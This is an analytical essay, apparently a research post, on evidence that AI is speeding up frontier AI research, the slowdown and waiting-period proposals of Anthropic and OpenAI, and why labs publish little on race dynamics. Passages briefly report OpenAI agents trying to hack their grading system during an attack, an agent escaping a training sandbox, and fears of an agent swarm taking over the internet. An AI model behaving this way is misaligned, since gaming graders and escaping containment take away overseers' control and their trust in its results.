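METR deserves a good deal of trust, but not unlimited trust. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticized their redactions, which gives it a reason to soften such criticism. However, Mowshowitz observes that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. A result that matched the team's expectations would be more worrying, because nobody else can see the evidence.

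### The threshold of doubled progress

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's contribution to research, rather than extra compute or other inputs, explains the change.

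Anthropic was close to a twofold speedup for months, and its public statements made it seem slightly further away than it was. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is literally correct for that figure, but most people would call it two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models available in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

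In early November, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, read the findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. By November 10, when it filed its second amendment to the S-1, Anthropic agreed that it had.

The public evidence doesn't quite establish this. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, and Brinsa notes that the company may have been relatively slow in part of that period. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a measured speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Anthropic's admission is more convincing than the published figures, because the company has data that outsiders don't and, being about to sell shares,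 had little reason to alarm people unnecessarily.

### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace at which capabilities improve, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work accounts for only part of that improvement.

A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Multiplying these gives "effective compute". Because they multiply, their growth rates add:

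growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each double twice a year, effective compute doubles four times a year. Twice that pace is eight doublings a year. If training compute still doubles only twice a year, algorithmic efficiency must double six times, three times as often as before.

The smaller compute's share of progress, the less algorithmic progress has to speed up to double the overall pace. If compute doubles once a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles twice, effective compute doubles three times. Doubling that pace requires six doublings a year. If compute growth stays the same, five of those must come from algorithms, 2.5 times as many as before. In general, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of 2 + *c*/*a*, where *c* is the growth rate of compute and *a* is the original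 growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in the following simple form:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. A 2.5-fold speed-up therefore requires 6.25 times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's findings, which gives four to nine times as much labour.

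She then raises this to about ten, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic used to offset the rising difficulty by hiring more people every year. Now that it is using up ideas twice as fast, its labour has to grow faster to maintain the new pace, but hiring hasn't accelerated to match. AI has to make up the difference, so the required speed-up is larger after several months than at the start.

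Cotra compares ten times the labour to researchers experiencing ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This isn't the same as turning every researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

Cotra notes how well her figure agrees with what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Employees answered by clicking on emojis, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point, as putting METR's range into the same formulas shows:

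| Overall speed-up | Labour needed if compute grew half as fast as algorithms | Labour needed if they grew equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 16 times | 25 times |

An employee poll could have produced almost any figure between two and 25 and still been consistent with METR's result. The required speed-up also depends on the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. If Anthropic had doubled the chips for experiments relative to its old trend, the nine in the table would fall to 4.5. If labour matters less than experiments do, the required speed-up is larger than Cotra's.

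If employees were four times as productive in March, as they estimated, algorithmic progress would have been twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the speed-up of at least 1.5 times that Mowshowitz cites from the Opus 5.5 system card in September. The surveys may therefore be more accurate than METR's criticism suggests, although both numbers are uncertain and could easily agree by chance.

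Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted. Anthropic had already described a bottleneck in June, when it said people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The adjustment that raises Cotra's estimate from nine to ten also counts against runaway acceleration, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more each month just to keep the pace steady.

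### Google DeepMind's different answer

Anthropic has promised that, if it has a clear lead, it will delay a model that dramatically accelerates research, so it has a reason to find out whether its rivals have sped up too. Google's public statements in the autumn of 2026 would have been little help in deciding whether that promise applied.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, as at Anthropic, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

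Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to tell the Financial Times the opposite. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster launches, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) adds that he linked it to Google's stronger position among frontier developers.

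These statements conflict less than they seem to. Faisal describes the technique as AI helping researchers to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that AI does this without people. If ideas are getting harder to find, Google's progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could be a major factor even if the rate of progress stays the same.

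A company can also release models more often without making faster progress toward the next generation. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, but they all belonged to the same generation, each with a different balance between speed and depth.

The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have described it favorably in a press interview. Google could resolve this by updating its index. If scores other than Argon's have stayed on the old trend, his remark is evidence of how Google works, but not of how fast it is improving.

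If both companies measured correctly, Anthropic has accelerated and Google had not by October. That would be surprising, since their technology is so similar. However, the companies use different indexes, and the low end of METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might fail completely, but thought it was in the public interest to be open about the goal.

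OpenAI's target of an AI intern describes a capability, so reaching it wouldn't show how much faster OpenAI's models were improving. A system might carry out every experiment a researcher assigns it while the company still waits weeks for training runs to finish. To measure the speedup, OpenAI would have to compare its progress before and after the intern started work, as METR did for Anthropic.

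*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives one of the few outside estimates that cover OpenAI. It estimates that AI made research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Engineering is only one part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller.

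Altman didn't mention that announcing a deadline for automating research might push rivals to move faster by giving them a date to beat. Anthropic or Google could have used it to justify moving people and chips to the same goal, though there is no evidence that they did. OpenAI apparently published the date without estimating how rivals would react, even though it had consulted forecasters about how they would react to GPT-4 about three years earlier.

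### What internal speed means for rivals

None of these studies measures competitive acceleration. Anthropic counted its own code, METR examined Anthropic's models, and Google reported on its own index. METR's figure of 1.4, which also covers other developers' models, describes how scores changed across the whole field but doesn't show whether Anthropic contributed to that change.

The effect of internal acceleration on the race depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend six weeks testing a model. If both companies double their pace, the rival needs only six weeks to reach Anthropic's current position, so the tests use up Anthropic's whole lead. If only Anthropic speeds up, its lead grows, and it can test for longer without losing it. A doubled pace could therefore make Anthropic either more or less able to take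 care, and METR's assessment isn't enough to determine which.

A company could also set off the first of these outcomes itself. When Anthropic announces that AI has made its engineers eight times as productive at writing code, it gives rivals a reason to copy its methods, just as Google learned from ChatGPT that people wanted chatbots. METR's conclusion is more persuasive because it comes from outsiders. A rival that was unsure whether to give its researchers more computing power for AI agents now has some evidence that doing so is worthwhile.

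Anthropic considered this danger when it redacted the evidence that could accelerate other developers. That decision is one of the few recorded judgements about a developer's effect on its rivals since OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. But Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of how much the evidence would help competitors, so outsiders can't tell whether the redactions prevent a faster race or mainly protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could ask METR, which has seen the redacted material, to estimate how many months it would save a competitor, and publish only that number.

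## Proposals by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down

In November 2025, OpenAI recommended that frontier labs agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", as Rediff (2025) reported. Over the following year, as AI began to speed up AI research, both OpenAI and Anthropic made more specific proposals.

### From the July petition to the September essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Signing did not require believing that it was already time to slow down. The same day, akrolsmir (2026) reproduced a list of 1,134 signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who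 help decide how fast their own companies move, were among those asking for a way to slow all developers at once.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed a pause by the company that summer. She argued that pacing means labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period.

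Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack, when they sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

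1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
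3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Embedded evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow the company down themselves. The other two steps would be hard to enforce without this check.

The same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had suggested early in the year that no company could slow down alone without regulators. The leaders of Google and of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had also publicly supported a slowdown, according to an antitrust suit that chatbot subscribers filed on September 18.

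### What Anthropic announced in November

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei described several voluntary measures and called them first steps that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company may lengthen two of them, the delay to its next model and the waiting period for new models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the number of staff the company is moving.

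| Measure | Terms | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed training | Pretraining of the next model starts in January instead of November, at least six weeks late | In effect; Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with safety and security by January |
| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research on making future models more capable | An experiment |
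| Staff | More than 100 technical employees move from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment | A decision about the current workforce |
| Releases | Anthropic holds back some launches, as it did with Mythos | Past practice |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff get employee-like access | A unilateral commitment since September; evaluators have started work |

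The waiting period leaves Anthropic some discretion, because someone has to judge which models advance the frontier and when their training has finished. On November 11, annawang (2026) had suggested a way to settle this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, then use that model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor would know which model the wait covered and when it began. Anthropic could get some of the same benefit by having its embedded evaluators record the dates.

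Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest he proposed. Reuters, in a report published by BNN Bloomberg, treats the difference as a sign of the pressure on the company from investors and competition. His proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would let the government block the release or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

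### How much time the measures would buy

Two groups of researchers quickly estimated how much the measures would delay very powerful AI. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

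| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. He generously assumes that the longer period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

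Even repeated waits delay a company fairly little because, as Gould and Bostock explain, its researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a company's old model makes its researchers twice as productive as they would be without AI, and its new one makes them four times as productive, then during a 14-day wait they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 56. They can make up the missing 28 in a week with the new model, so the wait delays the company by a week. If the new model would have raised their productivity only from 2 to 2.2, the delay is little more than a day. The rule therefore slows a company most after a big leap, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod" for AI that builds AI.

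The six-week delay has a much smaller effect by this measure. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic hasn't stopped its research, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

### Is six weeks a long time?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". He considers it substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay uses up almost half its lead. If Anthropic is only two weeks ahead, the delay puts it a month behind.

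This measures Anthropic's sacrifice reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of what everyone else gains. In September, Amodei hoped slowing down could add "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. Six weeks is at most 12% of that, even if the whole industry waits. If Anthropic waits alone and OpenAI trains a similar model in the meantime, the world may gain almost nothing.

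Amodei's reasoning starts from how close the competitors are, as would a study of competitive acceleration. Such a study would then estimate what OpenAI and Google will do while Anthropic waits, but Amodei doesn't appear to have published an estimate of this. Lifland's figure of two to three days concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how competitors will act. A rival planning a launch may care more about when the next Claude comes out, and six weeks could matter a good deal for that decision.

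### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei still thinks it made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

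The timing of a pause affects how much research time it adds. If models worth studying arrive in 2026 and dangerous ones in 2028, researchers have two years in between. A one-year pause in 2023 would have delayed both dates and left that gap unchanged, while a one-year pause in 2027 would delay only the dangerous models and give researchers three years.

But some preparations don't need advanced models. Governments could have used another year to write laws, and companies could have used it to secure their model weights. Anthropic is delaying its training run now partly to secure its weights. A slowdown would also have been cheaper in 2023, before Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases.

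Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 justification for training large models, which was partly that it needed to do safety research on them. If researchers could learn little about alignment from those models, this justification was weaker than it sounded. Amodei could answer that Anthropic needed the experience and the commercial position to study the models of 2026. That is plausible, but it would mean the early models were more useful for staying in the race than for safety research.

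### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after Amodei's essay, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. It wasn't simply a reply, because Pachocki had already proposed industry-wide limits a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Altman and Brockman set out two principles for the whole industry. OpenAI wrote:

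- "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people"
- "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place"

The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The second principle is close to Amodei's view that governments should be able to hold back a model whose safeguards haven't kept up with its capabilities.

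OpenAI's principles are much less definite than Anthropic's measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Stephen Downes called the principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little unfair, since companies have to agree to have limits before they can agree on what those limits are, although that first agreement doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

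OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers aren't left behind. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to contain it. OpenAI could learn a lot about race dynamics from that pause by working out how many weeks or customers it lost, and whether Anthropic or Google changed their plans when they heard about it.

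Neither company appears to have based its proposals on a published analysis of its own effect on rivals. OpenAI could at least reuse the forecasting method it commissioned for GPT-4. It could ask forecasters how Google would respond if OpenAI stopped at a particular perplexity for three months, and how the answer would change if Anthropic stopped too.

### Motives and authority

Some critics see a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for an IPO, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before it raised the idea of an industry-wide pause in June. OpenAI got a similar reception in November, when *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared the news of Altman's concern to a headline in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, because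 he runs one of the companies setting the pace.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computing power for their later training, so the next run might have started in January anyway. Others replied that faking a delay would risk Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain, and that an employee would probably expose the deception. They also pointed out that Anthropic had moved staff, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Anthropic could answer the question by letting its embedded evaluators confirm its schedule from before it decided to wait.

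Investors didn't seem to expect the six-week delay to hurt Anthropic. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that Monday, to $98.85. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or they may have liked its caution, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

Others object to who is making the decision. Karpf raises this question in the title of his essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Anthropic now decides whether its security is good enough to start training in January, and OpenAI decides when to end its own pauses. Both companies say they want this to change. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Lifland expects "many huge problems" if the government can block models, but prefers that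 to trusting companies to weigh the risks in the public interest.

### Should one company stop?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the steps are far too small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits will add 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that even this may be an overestimate.

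Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position known as SURA. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about negotiating, but would resume slowly if China seemed determined to race anyway.

Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued similarly that if the transition to superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well under Anthropic's lead and a 60% chance under a rival's, it seems unwise for Anthropic to stop alone.

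On those numbers, Anthropic should stop if doing so would make its rivals slow down or take more care, and so raise their chance of success from 60% to above 80%. If it would raise their chance only to 65%, Anthropic should continue. People can share every other assumption and still disagree about SURA because they expect different reactions from OpenAI and Google. Häggström's moral principle is meant to hold however rivals react, but most of the argument for and against stopping depends on their reaction, and neither company has published an estimate of it.

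### Studying the delay as a natural experiment

Anthropic's delay offers a chance to observe that effect. A natural experiment is an event that researchers didn't arrange but can study almost as if they had. Here, one company has postponed a training run by a known amount and announced it on a known date, so researchers can compare what rivals planned before November 30 with what they did afterwards:

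| Evidence | If rivals followed | If they ignored it | If they exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the next large training run | Later than planned | As planned | Earlier than planned |
| Time spent on safety tests | Longer | Unchanged | Shorter |
| Launch dates in 2027 | Later than planned | As planned | Moved into the gap before the next Claude |
| Chips and staff | More for safety work | Unchanged | More for training |
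| Marketing | They announce delays of their own | No change | They tell Anthropic's customers that it is falling behind |

Launch dates would show very little without the original plans, which evaluators embedded at each developer could supply. The White House accord encourages developers to have such evaluators, who could keep a sealed record of planned launch dates and later publish only how many weeks those dates had moved.

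Other events would still confuse the results. OpenAI had slowed down in September for its own reasons, new chips may arrive early or late, and a new Congress takes office in January amid growing calls for AI regulation. There are too few frontier developers for researchers to average out these differences. But they could ask the people who set the schedules why a date had changed, and look for memos that mentioned Anthropic.

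A six-week delay may also be too small to produce a clear response, as in Gan's main example. If Lifland is right that the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, rivals have little to gain by exploiting it. Any rival that slowed down would probably be responding to the announcement, perhaps because its staff asked why it wasn't doing the same. That would be some evidence for Amodei's race to the top.

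Anthropic could make the experiment more informative by asking forecasters before January what each rival will do if the delay ends on time and if it lasts another three months. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safety and security aren't good enough, which would give researchers a second delay to compare with the first.

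## Why companies publish so little on this

OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might affect rivals, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have done the same for its delay. In most of the nine cases, the company published nothing that measured its own effect on the race. These prominent cases could mislead, though, because a company might have put such a study in a little-noticed research paper. Two surveys of what AI companies publish offer a broader check.

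### What the surveys counted

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked at technical work on making AI systems safe. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies and subjects, and compared the companies with universities.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
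| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, plus Meta and Microsoft |
| Safety papers | 80 | 1,178, of which 383 came from companies |
| Categories | Human feedback (39% of papers), interpreting models' inner workings (24%), robustness (13%), safety evaluations (11%) and seven smaller ones | Testing, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, privacy and security |
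| Left out | Policy research, and anything not written up as a paper | System cards and product promotions |

Neither survey has a category for race dynamics. In the second, a study of a company's effect on its rivals would probably fall under policy and governance, which Strauss and colleagues found was consistently a low priority for companies. But a single paper would make up less than 0.3% of the companies' total, so it could easily go unnoticed in a broad category.

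Both surveys also omit OpenAI's two most relevant publications. Askell and colleagues wrote about competition and safety in 2019, before the period either survey covers, and OpenAI described its GPT-4 forecasts in a system card. So the surveys are good evidence that race dynamics isn't an established research topic at these companies, but they can't rule out occasional work on it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but concentrates on technical ways to deal with the first two. Researchers generally use "structural risk" for harm that comes from how people, companies and governments interact, rather than from one malicious user or one faulty model. A race between developers is a standard example. A technical paper can reasonably leave this out, since no training method will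 stop two companies from pushing each other to move faster. But Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparable paper about its own part in the race.

The claim that companies publish little about their effect on rivals seems right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It seems plausible for other companies too, but the evidence is thinner. Strauss and colleagues took Meta's papers from a public database without also searching the company's website, so they probably missed some. Their search terms would also have missed any Microsoft paper on competition between developers unless its title or abstract mentioned language models or something similar. Neither survey covers SpaceXAI.

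### A wider gap in company research

Companies also neglect other effects of their products. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Only six papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

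A company can study its own users much more easily than it can study its rivals. It has records of its users' conversations, and antitrust law doesn't stop it from reading them. If companies still publish little about their users, the cause is probably more general than the difficulty of studying rivals. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, arguing that the companies with the best data have the least reason to study harm in public.

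The comparison with universities somewhat weakens the argument made by Strauss and colleagues. Academic researchers have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same high-stakes areas. Strauss and colleagues say academics can't get the data they need. That may well be true, but researchers everywhere may also prefer problems they can solve with a better model.

Six explanations are worth considering for the lack of work on rivals in particular. If one of them were the main reason, companies should behave in a particular way:

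| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The effect is too hard to measure | Companies publish rough estimates, and better ones where they have records |
| Staff believe there is no effect | They make no effort to avoid speeding up rivals, and would happily publish evidence that they don't |
| Courts or regulators could use the findings | Companies also keep quiet about dangers that could cost them more in court |
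| The analysis would reveal plans to rivals | Companies publish edited versions, or wait until the plans are out of date |
| Antitrust law discourages joint study | Companies don't study the race together, but do study it separately |
| Managers control what staff publish | Researchers complain about limits, and unflattering results stay private |

### Too hard, or not worth studying?

Any estimate of a company's effect on its rivals will be uncertain, but companies publish other uncertain estimates. Anthropic reported its employees' guesses about their own productivity and let METR publish a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. In 2023, OpenAI described its method for forecasting acceleration even though it called the method "still experimental". Asking forecasters the same questions about a new model is no harder now than it was in 2023.

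Difficulty is a poor explanation for the absence of studies, because a hard question can still be studied with wide error bars. Studies of the easier parts of the subject, such as the effect of distillation on Chinese labs, are also missing.

Some staff may expect such research to find nothing. An employee who agrees with Amodei's argument that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast might consider a study of Anthropic's effect on OpenAI a waste of time.

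Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave a slightly different account when he resigned in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

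People who feel locked in a race may still think they affect it. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI might continue but release its next model two months later than it otherwise would have. In that case, the pause would have slowed the race without stopping it.

Anthropic's conduct seems inconsistent with a belief that it has no effect. It held back the first Claude partly to avoid speeding up the field, and it gave the same reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. Amodei has written that being ahead accelerates other developers. If the company thought its effect was close to zero, a study confirming this would help it answer critics such as Zarkesh, although it would also weaken the idea of a race to the top. Disbelief in any effect therefore doesn't explain the company's silence very well, though it might explain why some individuals aren't curious.

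### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

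The case relies heavily on what people at these companies wrote publicly. According to the complaint, the coordination took place largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July statement by employees, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

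The plaintiffs object that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI "could kill us all" but thinks private agreements between powerful companies would make this more likely.

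Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his September essay he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them by granting a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman disagreed, saying safety work could go ahead without one. A court may eventually decide whether such talks need a waiver. When four industry leaders publicly support the same idea, it isn't obviously an agreement to do anything, but the suit shows that such statements can be expensive to defend.

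Antitrust concerns are a fairly good explanation for the lack of joint studies. To measure their effects on one another properly, OpenAI and Google would have to compare launch plans and chip orders, and regulators have good reasons to object to competitors doing that.

Antitrust law explains the lack of joint studies much better than the lack of studies by single companies. OpenAI didn't need Google's help to commission forecasts about GPT-4. Publishing a forecast could still carry some legal risk. If OpenAI announced that Google would probably respond to a three-month delay of OpenAI's next model by delaying its own by two, a plaintiff could describe this as an invitation to Google to slow down. But a study of a model released three years ago wouldn't be such an invitation, and companies don't publish those either.

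### Fear of courts and fear of rivals

Companies also have to fear lawsuits other than antitrust cases. Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risks might be used against it in litigation, and the subscribers' suit suggests the warning was sensible. Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about their deployed products an "economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure."

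But people at Anthropic make public statements that sound much worse than admitting that their launch made a rival hurry. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

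A lawyer suing Anthropic over an accident would find those posts very useful. An estimate that Claude brought a competitor's launch forward by a month would be less useful, because the competitor chose its own launch date. Fear of lawsuits is probably not the main reason companies say so little about race dynamics, since they are more open about the dangers of their own models. However, Hubinger and Marks were speaking for themselves, and a company's lawyers may be stricter about a formal report.

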